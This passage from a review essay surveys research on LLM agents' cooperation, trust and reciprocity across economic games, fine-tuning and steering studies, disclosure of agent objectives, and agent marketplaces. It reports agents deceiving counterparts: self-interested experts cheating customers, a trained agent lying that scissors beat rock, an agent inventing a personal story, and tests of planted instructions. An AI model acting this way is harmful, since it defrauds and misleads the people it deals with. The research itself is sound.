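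Phelps and Russell also describe an experiment by Fulin Guo in which GPT-3.5 agents were told to consider social preferences as well as profit and strategy. These agents cooperated more than agents without the instruction, especially if they had defected in the first round while their partner cooperated. They may have been repaying the partner's kindness, or they may have disliked being ahead of their partner, which is the explanation Phelps and Russell favour. A control like Cox's, in which chance determines the partner's first move, would distinguish these explanations.

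### How well the instructions hold up

A persona has little effect on some models. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 personas for four small open models. Each agent played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. In each round, the players talked, then each chose to split or steal, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma above.

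Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most of their games, although the personas included a car salesman who always thinks of his own pocket and a man who doesn't trust smooth talkers. The two Gemma models varied more. Across all four models, trusting and dutiful personas cooperated the most, and self-interested and analytical ones stole more often.

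One persona was a vengeful man who retaliates when someone betrays him, which is in effect an instruction for negative reciprocity. The experiment hardly tested this instruction, because GPT-4.1 mini seldom stole from an agent that was splitting. The number of games also works out to only one per combination of persona, model and temperature setting (which controls how random a model's answers are), so the results for any single persona are weak. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' general tendency to cooperate makes the personas' effect hard to isolate.

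Erlei reported that wording had little effect on his experts' honesty, but gave no figures, and larger changes can matter a lot. Leon and colleagues cite a study by Proverbio and colleagues in which models cooperated more when prompted in English than in Arabic or Mandarin, and in which cooperative and selfish personalities didn't always shift behaviour as game theory would predict. Phelps and Russell found some variation even among three versions of GPT-3.5. An owner who has tested an instruction on one model in one language can't assume it will work the same way after an update or a translation.

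**Long interactions.** In the 16-round markets, under-treatment by experts with social objectives stayed about level or fell over time. Over-treatment was less stable. Among inequity-averse experts whom consumers could recognise, it fell by about 4 percentage points per round without a rule and rose by almost 3 under verifiability. But Erlei and Meub's software processed each question separately and supplied the instructions and a summary of past rounds each time, so the experts never had to follow an instruction they had read thousands of words earlier, as an agent might in a long negotiation.

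Wang and colleagues' agents, which were instructed to be cooperative, kept cooperating even though many people broke their promises to them. Following the instruction so consistently made the agents easy to exploit. Leon and colleagues describe a similar concern in a study by Sakai and colleagues, where giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 an agreeable personality made all three more cooperative and so possibly easier to exploit.

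None of these partners tried to talk the agent out of its instructions. The consumers in the market studies couldn't send messages, so they couldn't claim, for example, that fairness required a refund. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment could write what they liked, but only in two short exchanges with each agent. A customer who bargains for an hour, or another company's agent that bargains thousands of times, would be a much harder test of a one-sentence instruction about fairness.

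## Giving agents social preferences by training

An objective prompt works only while it stays in the agent's instructions. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The owner doesn't have to restate a trained preference and can't delete it by editing the prompt, although a contrary instruction or further training may weaken it. Nobody can identify the preference by inspecting the weights, so researchers have to infer it from the agent's choices.

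### Two kinds of economic agent

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, which means they continued the finished model's training on a small set of new examples. They wanted one version to be selfish and the other to follow a rule associated with Kant, to act as you would want everyone to act. If M(x, y) is the average payoff from playing strategy x against people who play y, the two utilities are:

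Selfish: U = M(x, y)

Moral: U = (1 − w) · M(x, y) + w · M(x, x)

M(x, x) is what the agent would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and w is the weight on that payoff, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.5. A companion paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, argues that a utility function makes the intended behaviour more explicit than a word like "fairness", which evaluators may apply differently.

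All the training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice. The agent is equally likely to play either role, so its strategy specifies an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Lu and colleagues drew payoffs between 0 and 100, then computed the best strategy by assuming that others cooperate as often as people expected in an earlier experiment (33% as first player, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection).

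In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection pays 38 each. A lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The paper works out the selfish answer, and the same formulas give the other figures here:

| Strategy | Average payoff against people | Average payoff if both players use it | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, return cooperation, answer defection with defection | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
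| Cooperate first, always defect second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The selfish type cooperates when it moves first, because enough people return cooperation, but it never returns cooperation itself. The moral type gives up 1.5 points when playing people because everyone would gain 19 if they all did the same.

The formula has no term for the other player's kindness, although the moral strategy looks like reciprocity. Two players using this strategy would never have to respond to a defection, so when the other player does defect, only self-interest affects the agent's choice and it defects too.

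Each version learned from 400 examples with the reasoning written out. In 80% of them, the best strategy differed from the one that altruism, inequity aversion and other alternatives would produce, so the model couldn't learn the right answers just by choosing the kind option.

### How the trained agents played

Lu and colleagues then tested both versions in 50 sessions of one-shot games with varying payoffs. In this trust game, the first player either invests or doesn't, and the second either returns a fixed share or keeps everything. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

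| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Repays in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
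| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish version learned to defect as the second player, as intended. But it always cooperated as the first player, even though its formula favored defecting, which would have paid more on average given how it expected others to play. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because cooperating first was the best choice in many of the training examples. The moral version became more sensitive to payoffs. When taking turns at exploitation would have paid more on average than mutual cooperation, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time.

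The training transferred poorly to other games. In both this trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, the second player chooses between equal payoffs and a larger payoff at the other's expense. Yet the selfish version never returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and repaid trust 55% of the time. It also rejected every ultimatum offer of 15 points, although rejecting gave it only 10. The untrained model had accepted 54% of those offers, so training made it less selfish in that case.

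The moral agent didn't follow its formula closely either. In two versions of the trust game, repaying gives each player 50, while keeping the money splits the payoffs 80–20 in one version and 90–10 in the other. The average is 50 either way, so it wouldn't rise if everyone repaid, and under the formula the agent should keep the money. It repaid 30% of the time in one version and 100% in the other. Lu and colleagues estimated the agent's w at 0.41, fairly close to the target, but also found a strong aversion to being ahead that wasn't in the formula.

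Affonso classifies a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates at least 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and at most 10% of the time after the partner defects. GPT-4o met both thresholds before and after the moral training. But Lu and colleagues' agents stated their choices for every situation in advance, so they never responded to an actual partner.

Lu and colleagues also tried describing the two types in GPT-4o's prompt without training it. With either description, GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate that changed little with payoffs. This was a weak test of prompting, because the descriptions contained no formula and answers were limited to 20 characters, which left no room for visible reasoning. The one-sentence objectives given to GPT-5.1 in the expert market had much larger effects.

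### Prices and self-driving cars

The same versions of GPT-4o then set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.93. Lu and colleagues used one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that encouraged undercutting the rival.

| Pair of sellers | Average price, long-run profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
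|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues describe the moral version's low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference. But the utility they trained predicts high prices, because it gives weight to what a seller would earn if both firms charged its price, and that profit peaks at 1.93. In a single round, two sellers with w at 0.5 would settle on about 1.71, well above the competitive price. This figure isn't in the paper but follows from its demand function. The model may have learned a loose idea of moral behaviour that includes treating customers well, although the formula for sellers doesn't include this.

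Low prices are good for customers, but this result is hard to count as a successful transfer of a utility function, and it rests on only three runs per condition. The prompt still changed the moral version's price by 0.20, so training hadn't made the agent independent of its instructions.

In the car test, each agent rated from 0 to 100 how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The selfish version's rating was 20 if a family member was travelling with it and 87.5 if a co-worker was. The moral version's ratings were about 66 and 67, almost the same as untrained GPT-4o's 66 and 71.

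Lu and colleagues take the selfish version's shift as a sign of self-interest. But the agent was a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers whoever else is inside. The selfish version had almost no interest in that car, with scores of 0 and 1.

### Rewards for moral choices

Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches a model to imitate correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own choices, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

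Lu and colleagues built partly on 2024 work by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who trained LLM agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral values put directly into the reward. A utilitarian reward is based on consequences, such as the sum of both players' points, while a deontological reward is based on the action itself, for example by deducting points for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

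An agent that maximises the combined score should cooperate even with a partner who always defects. An agent that is instead penalised for betraying cooperators can stop helping a defector. But the penalty doesn't apply to the opening move, when the partner has no record, so it gives the agent no direct reason to trust a stranger.

A model trained this way may have learned a rule about payoff tables, so testing it on other two-choice games can't fully show whether the training carries over. *Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and not after training on pairwise reciprocity games. It also happened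 only when the game's complexity suited the model's ability.

This result complicates any attempt to instil a general disposition by teaching reciprocity. One possible reason for it is that a model trained on a pairwise game learns how to handle one opponent's moves, while a model trained on a public goods game learns to consider a group. But the result concerns harmful actions in general, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would repay a stranger's trust.

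*MoralReason* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on written moral dilemmas and tested them on dilemmas unlike those in training. The models moved towards utilitarian or deontological answers as intended, but training for virtue ethics was less successful. The dilemmas include no partner who can return or betray trust, so the answers don't show how the agent would respond to one.

### Training agents to reciprocate

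Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared fixed kindness with a trained form of reciprocity in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model plays against itself and each side is rewarded for its own points. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games. Some had been fairly cooperative before training, so an owner who trains an agent only to earn more could unintentionally remove its cooperative habits.

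Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each choice. Leaving aside the discounting of later rounds, the weight on the agent's choice in round t is:

A(t) + c · B(t) · P(t)

A(t) is how much better the agent did from that round onward than in comparable practice games, and B(t) is the same measure for its partner. P(t) adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and c is a positive constant. If the game has been going well for the agent, P(t) is positive and training reinforces choices that help the partner. If it has been going badly, training discourages those choices. This is reciprocity towards results, since the formula doesn't include the partner's intentions.

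In the most relevant of their games, two players divide ten coins. In each round, a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If both tell the truth and leave the coins to whoever values them more, each earns an average of 50 per round, compared with 27.5 if both claim everything.

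The table shows how agents based on Qwen 2.5 7B did. The cooperative agents had learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Another cooperative agent | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Another reciprocal agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

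The cooperative agents did best among themselves but lost heavily to a greedy partner. The reciprocal agents mostly protected themselves. In one sample game, a reciprocal agent punished a greedy claim and resumed cooperating once its partner did. But the reciprocal agents also took advantage of partners who were always kind, so they were not fully trustworthy.

The trained behaviour extended to new partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to beat a fixed reciprocal agent, it learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Simple prompts asking for tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two richer games.

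It is less clear whether the behaviour extends to new games, because the researchers trained separate agents for each game. The method was also unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents, and all three runs using the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text.

### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Comparing the activations behind generous and selfish answers gives a direction that researchers can add to the model as it runs:

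new activation = old activation ± s · d

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) adds a moral direction to the model's activations at every position in the prompt. It scales the direction to the activations' usual size, so a strength of 0.10 changes them by about 10% on average. The scaling is meant to prevent oversteering.

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism raised a model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55, more than half of its money. A player who wanted equal shares would stop at half, so the steering seems to have produced generosity beyond fairness. Steering the other way had weaker and less consistent effects. The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction inside the model.

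A steering direction may also reflect something other than concern for the recipient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering reasoning models towards sadness also raised their giving. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 655 internal features that differed between generous and selfish choices, and also applied it to reasoning questions and to decisions about risk and delay. Such checks matter because a general change in mood or carelessness with money could look like altruism in a single game.

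Higher giving in a dictator game is evidence of generosity but not of reciprocity, because a steered agent might give just as much to someone who had cheated it. Researchers could test for reciprocity by applying the same steering in a trust game and comparing how much the agent returns after a generous transfer, a stingy one, and one set by chance. Steering is also easier to remove than training, since whoever runs the model can set the steering strength to zero.

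### Trusting a stranger after training

None of these studies tested whether training can make a wary agent trust strangers. Lu and colleagues' one-shot trust game comes closest, but GPT-4o already invested 97% of the time, so it had almost no room to become more trusting. Training o3-mini and o4-mini would have been a better test, because Lu and colleagues found that these two small reasoning models almost never cooperated or invested.

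Advantage Alignment may do little to encourage cooperation in a single encounter. Before the first round, the agent has no past results, so P is zero and the extra term disappears. In a game with only one move each, the method therefore reduces to the ordinary reinforcement learning that made the models greedy. The reciprocal agents did open with cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that could increase their rewards in later rounds. An agent trained in long games might still cooperate in a one-shot game, which would be easy to test.

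Another gap is that none of these studies put a trained agent in a credence-goods market, where a customer may never learn that an expert overcharged. In the coin game, by contrast, the players see each other's hands after every round, so they discover any lies and can respond.

Lu and colleagues' moral formula does make a prediction for it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be the expert or the consumer, and would enter the market as a consumer. Then w works like the weight the earlier altruist places on the customer's money. At prices of 5 and 8, the agent should treat a big problem properly if w is above 0.4, but overcharge for a small one at any w below 1, so with w at 0.5 it would act like the same safe but expensive mechanic.

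This calculation assumes, as the training examples did, that the agent could be either the buyer or the seller. A firm's sales agent is always the seller. Considering what would happen if every seller behaved as it does gives the agent no financial reason to treat customers well. Before relying on this kind of training, a firm would need to test the agent in a fixed role, with customers who can't check its work.

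## Agents that act for people, and disclosure of their objectives

The owner of an LLM agent can write down its objective, and a customer could in principle read it, whereas a human seller can't show a customer their motives in this way. In the simulated markets, consumers never saw the experts' objectives, so even honest experts often had no customers. Seeing the objective would give consumers some evidence about a stranger before they take a risk, so they would need less initial trust.

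### Handing the business to an agent

In the last experiment of his 2025 paper, Erlei let human experts delegate their pricing, diagnosis and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the earnings going to the expert. Each expert chose whether to delegate six times, once for each combination of the three rules and two kinds of agent. One kind always had the objective of maximising the expert's payoff. For the other, the expert chose the objective from four prompts, including the self-interested, inequity-averse and efficiency-loving ones.

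A large majority delegated under every rule, even when the only agent available was the self-interested one. Letting people choose the agent's objective raised the share who delegated by 6 percentage points with no rule or with liability, and by 9 points under verifiability.

Among the experts who delegated, self-interested and efficiency-loving were by far the most popular objectives, and 20% chose inequity-averse. A small majority picked an objective that took the consumer's payoff into account. The experts didn't know that consumers might see their choices, so they weren't choosing objectives to attract customers. Their choices didn't vary with the rule, although the rule strongly affects what Claude does under each objective.

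People will pass some concern for customers on to an agent when given the option. Without it, most still delegated, and the agent cheated on their behalf. Irlenbusch notes in his survey that people sometimes delegate to AI strategically to avoid responsibility. Avoiding responsibility may have appealed to some of these experts, but the experiment didn't test for it.

### What consumers did with the information

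Erlei then recruited 610 consumers, who saw each expert's prices and whether the expert had delegated. Some also saw the agent's objective. The table gives average earnings per person, including people who didn't trade. Efficiency is again the share of the maximum possible income.

| Rule | Agent's objective | Could consumers see it? | Consumers who entered | Efficiency | Each consumer earned | Each expert earned |
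|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| None | Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| None | Always self-interested | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| None | Always self-interested | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Verifiability | Chosen by the expert | Yes | 83% | 72% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Verifiability | Chosen by the expert | No | 68% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
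| Verifiability | Always self-interested | Yes | 58% | 47% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Verifiability | Always self-interested | No | 71% | 56% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Liability | Chosen by the expert | Yes | 87% | 94% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Liability | Chosen by the expert | No | 76% | 83% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Liability | Always self-interested | Yes | 76% | 85% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Liability | Always self-interested | No | 79% | 91% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

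When experts could choose the objective and consumers could see it, the market with no rule reached 74% efficiency, compared with 61% in the all-human market. When consumers couldn't see it, efficiency was 52%, about the same as when every agent was self-interested.

Disclosing a selfish objective deterred some consumers from entering the market and left consumers better off. With no rule, consumers earned 1.2 each when agents' selfish objectives were hidden, less than the 1.6 they would have earned if nobody had traded. Disclosure cut entry from 70% to 56% and raised consumers' earnings to 2.1. The paper reports the same test statistics for this fall in entry as for the rise in entry when experts chose the objective, which looks like a copying error. With about 150 consumers in each condition, the fall would still be significant at the 5% level.

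When all four experts had delegated to a visibly self-interested agent and there was no rule, 32% of consumers still entered, although they could expect to earn nothing. This group is small, but its behavior suggests that some people don't work out what an agent's objective means for them.

### How disclosure moves customers

Claude's prices show why hidden objectives were so damaging. With no rule, the self-interested agent charged 3 and 5, while the efficiency-loving and inequity-averse agents charged 4 and 8. The self-interested agent can charge less because it always cheats and never pays for the expensive treatment. A consumer who thinks all the agents are equally likely to be honest should prefer the lower prices, but the self-interested agent's offer is worth 0 to the consumer on average, while an honest agent's offer of 4 and 8 is worth 4.

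When the agents' objectives were hidden, 53% of the consumers who entered went to a self-interested agent and 20% to an efficiency-loving one. When the objectives were visible, the shares were 11% and 58%. The experts didn't know about the disclosure, so the mix of agents was not a response to it. Consumers made similar switches under the other two rules.

Most of the efficiency gain came from these switches, not from higher entry. If entry had risen from 66% to 80% while consumers kept choosing the same kinds of expert, efficiency would have been only about 57%. This figure follows from the paper's entry rates and incomes, though the paper doesn't report it.

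Disclosure also reversed which objective earned more. A self-interested agent earns 3 from each customer, and an honest one charging 4 and 8 earns 2. With hidden objectives, for every 100 consumers who entered, self-interested agents would therefore have earned a total of 159 and efficiency-loving agents 40. With visible objectives, the totals would have been 33 and 116.

Human experts who hadn't delegated also lost customers when consumers could see that other experts' agents had social objectives. Most of these humans were probably honest, but they had no objective to disclose. When every agent was openly self-interested and there was no rule, the share of consumers choosing a human rose from 20% to 53%.

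Disclosing an agent's objective doesn't guarantee how it will behave. In the all-agent markets with liability, Claude's efficiency-loving experts usually overcharged, unlike its inequity-averse ones, and Erlei reports that Claude made the same treatment decisions in this experiment. Consumers would therefore have done better with the inequity-averse agent, but disclosure raised the efficiency-loving agent's share from 27% to 41%. "Maximise the total payoff" sounds generous, and people would need to know a lot about the market to see that it permits overcharging.

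All of these consumers were people. No LLM consumer in Erlei or in Erlei and Meub saw the experts' objectives, so it isn't known whether disclosure would restore trade between agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consumers refused even low-risk offers when they had no guarantee, and they might still refuse if they saw the experts' objectives.

### Making a disclosed objective credible

In the experiment, the researcher told consumers the agent's objective and made sure the agent had it. In a real market, the claim would come from the operator, who could publish one prompt and run another. Erlei expects consumers to treat such claims as cheap talk, because every expert would claim to care about them whether or not it was true. The market would then work as it does without disclosure.

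Entering is worthwhile only if the claim is likely enough to be true. At prices of 4 and 8, this entry threshold is 66% with no rule but 20% under verifiability. Disclosure and verifiability therefore support each other.

An operator has a strong reason to lie. At 4 and 8, it earns 2 from each customer if the agent is honest and 6 if the agent cheats. Suppose that an audit catches a false claim with probability *a* and that the operator then pays a fine of *F* for each customer it misled. Lying stops paying when:

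a · F > 4

If audits catch one false claim in ten, the fine has to exceed 40 per customer, or 20 times the honest profit. This simple illustration ignores any damage to the operator's reputation.

Checking that the published sentence matches the one in the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the rest of the prompt and the choice of model also affect what an agent does. Adding examples to the prompt changed the selfish Claude experts' prices, and GPT-5.1 and Claude set different prices when given the same objective. An operator could also fine-tune a model to respond to "be fair" in an unusual way.

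An auditor would learn more by testing what the agent does. The auditor could send it customers whose problems are already known, then record the treatment and the bill each one receives. The test would work only if the agent could not recognise it, and the auditor would have to repeat it after each change to the model or prompt. This method would best suit services that an agent provides many times with the same setup. The auditor could also run the same agent on the same case hundreds of times, which is not possible when auditing people.

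Liability avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on whether the problem was solved, which the customer can see, and not on what the agent was trying to do. Under liability, efficiency did not differ significantly across the four disclosure conditions. Erlei estimates that disclosing chosen objectives in markets without liability produces a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 for liability itself. Disclosure is therefore most useful where liability is hard to enforce, as in medicine. As an intermediate option, operators could instead be liable for false statements about their agents. This would require proof of what the operator stated and what the prompt was, but not of which treatment was right.

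Operators may not disclose their agents' objectives voluntarily. With no rule, experts as a group earned the most (1.9 each) when all the agents were self-interested and consumers couldn't see the agents' objectives. Under verifiability, experts earned the most when they chose the objectives and consumers could see them. Erlei recommends serious discussion of transparency rules but warns against imposing one objective on every industry, because the same objective can produce honesty under one rule and fraud under another.

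### Choosing among AI systems of uncertain quality

In a related experiment, *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of disclosing the quality of AI systems. Participants worked through three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Some of these were low-quality systems, which the researchers call "lemons", after Akerlof's bad used cars.

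Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Participants saw no scores, the accuracy score alone, or both scores. The share of lemons was low, medium or high, and only participants in the high-share market saw both scores.

Without any scores, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly over the rounds. Showing the accuracy score didn't make people delegate more often, but it helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. This benefit shrank when most systems were bad.

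People given full information saw both scores and avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

This experiment is relevant to first encounters because its market was designed to be so large that people could learn little about one system from using another. But it hid the systems' ability, and poor data does not give a system a motive to cheat. The experiment supports the narrower point that even a partial label can redirect people to better options without making them more willing to rely on AI. In Erlei's expert market, disclosing chosen objectives both redirected people to better options and made them more willing to rely on AI.

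The paper's review of earlier research also bears on the credibility of disclosure. Sellers publish favourable facts and bury the rest, although in theory, if buyers can verify claims and disclosure is free, good sellers will disclose and buyers will assume the worst about those who stay silent. Independent checks have often helped. Hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also led providers to avoid high-risk patients, which can improve a provider's score. An agent that knows its auditor's test could respond in a similar way.

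### How owners shape their agents

An objective is only a small part of what an owner tells an agent. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Each person wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulations before submitting them. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so any price between the two divided a gain of $4,000. Each person earned a bonus based on how much of that gain their two agents won.

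Everyone therefore had the same goal, yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. If the agents had simply carried out the goal, any differences would have come from randomness in the model. The owners' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* also reports that the owners' gender and personality help predict the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people, although the agents had no information about their owners.

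These results suggest that a one-line disclosure of an agent's objective is not enough. All these agents could truthfully have declared the same objective, yet a counterpart would have fared very differently depending on who wrote the rest of the prompt. Imas and colleagues call one source of this problem "specification hazard". Instructions can't cover every situation, so the agent fills the gaps in ways its owner may not foresee.

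The experiment doesn't show whether trusting people produce trusting agents. The bonus gave everyone a selfish goal, which was meant to keep their own preferences out of the results. The car's history was also known, and either side could walk away without a loss, so an agent could make a deal without trusting its counterpart.

In a larger competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warm agents tended to do better than cold or ruthless ones, though many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Warmth here means a manner of negotiating, which a dishonest agent could adopt as easily as an honest one.

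### Agents trading on people's behalf

Outside short economic games, there is very little evidence about trust between agents that meet for the first time. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate supplier deals, but this does not show how much the agents trust anyone.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the order included everything they had asked for, and the main measure was customers' total gain after paying.

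When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total gain fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

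An agent that pays the first stranger who makes an offer is more likely failing to compare offers than showing trust. In these runs, the agent risked a poor match or a high price, but not a business that took the money and delivered something else. Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest tactics such as fake awards, invented reviews and planted instructions. These tests show whether an agent can be fooled, but not whether it recognises a risk and accepts it, as trust would require.

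Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents traded for a week without consulting the employees. In the run whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

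Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People didn't notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This suggests that it is also worth disclosing which model the other side is using.

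In the Anthropic study, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once the analysis accounted for higher asking prices. Imas and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with prompts mattering a great deal and models very little. The contrast could be due to the Anthropic study's small size or to its prompts, which came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants wrote detailed strategies and had money at stake.

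These agents committed their owners to deals with agents they had no record of, at least at the start of the week. But the owners were colleagues, so anyone who misdescribed a bicycle would have had to face the buyer at work. One volunteer asked for a friendly agent for this reason. The trial didn't measure honesty, but one agent made up a story about moving into a new home, so an agent can evidently mislead a stranger without any motive to cheat.

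### Reciprocity on a social network of agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, whose members are AI agents. It opened in late January 2026, and several studies report low "reciprocity" there. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed its first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents were active. If one agent had replied to another, the chance that the other had ever replied to it was about 20%, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. More than 93% of comments got no reply.

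*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 120,000 agents over 40 days. It put reciprocity at 3.3% and found that 91% of agents that started a discussion never returned to it. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents, also found little emotional reciprocity, although the agents responded strongly to social rewards.

In these network studies, "reciprocity" means replying to those who reply to you. Replying takes an agent almost no effort, so it is poor evidence of a social preference. You also can't reliably judge someone's honesty with strangers by how often they answer messages.

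The low reply rates may also simply reflect the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. Changes to the site's limits and filters altered behaviour immediately, while general advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step on the list. The agents also keep no lasting memory between sessions, so they may be unable to tell who was kind to them earlier.

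People's influence on the agents is another complication. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that reciprocity was suppressed, but cautions that people design the agents and write their prompts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that one can't tell from public posts alone how much comes from the human and how much from the agent.

Payments between agents would provide a more direct test. Holtz found many messages asking agents to send cryptocurrency, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on the site, 3,529 of them with confirmed transactions. If one agent paid another it had never dealt with for something promised later, that would be an act of initial trust with real stakes. The transaction counts don't show who paid whom or why, so a researcher would have to match payments to the conversations that led to them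 and check whether the promised goods or services arrived.
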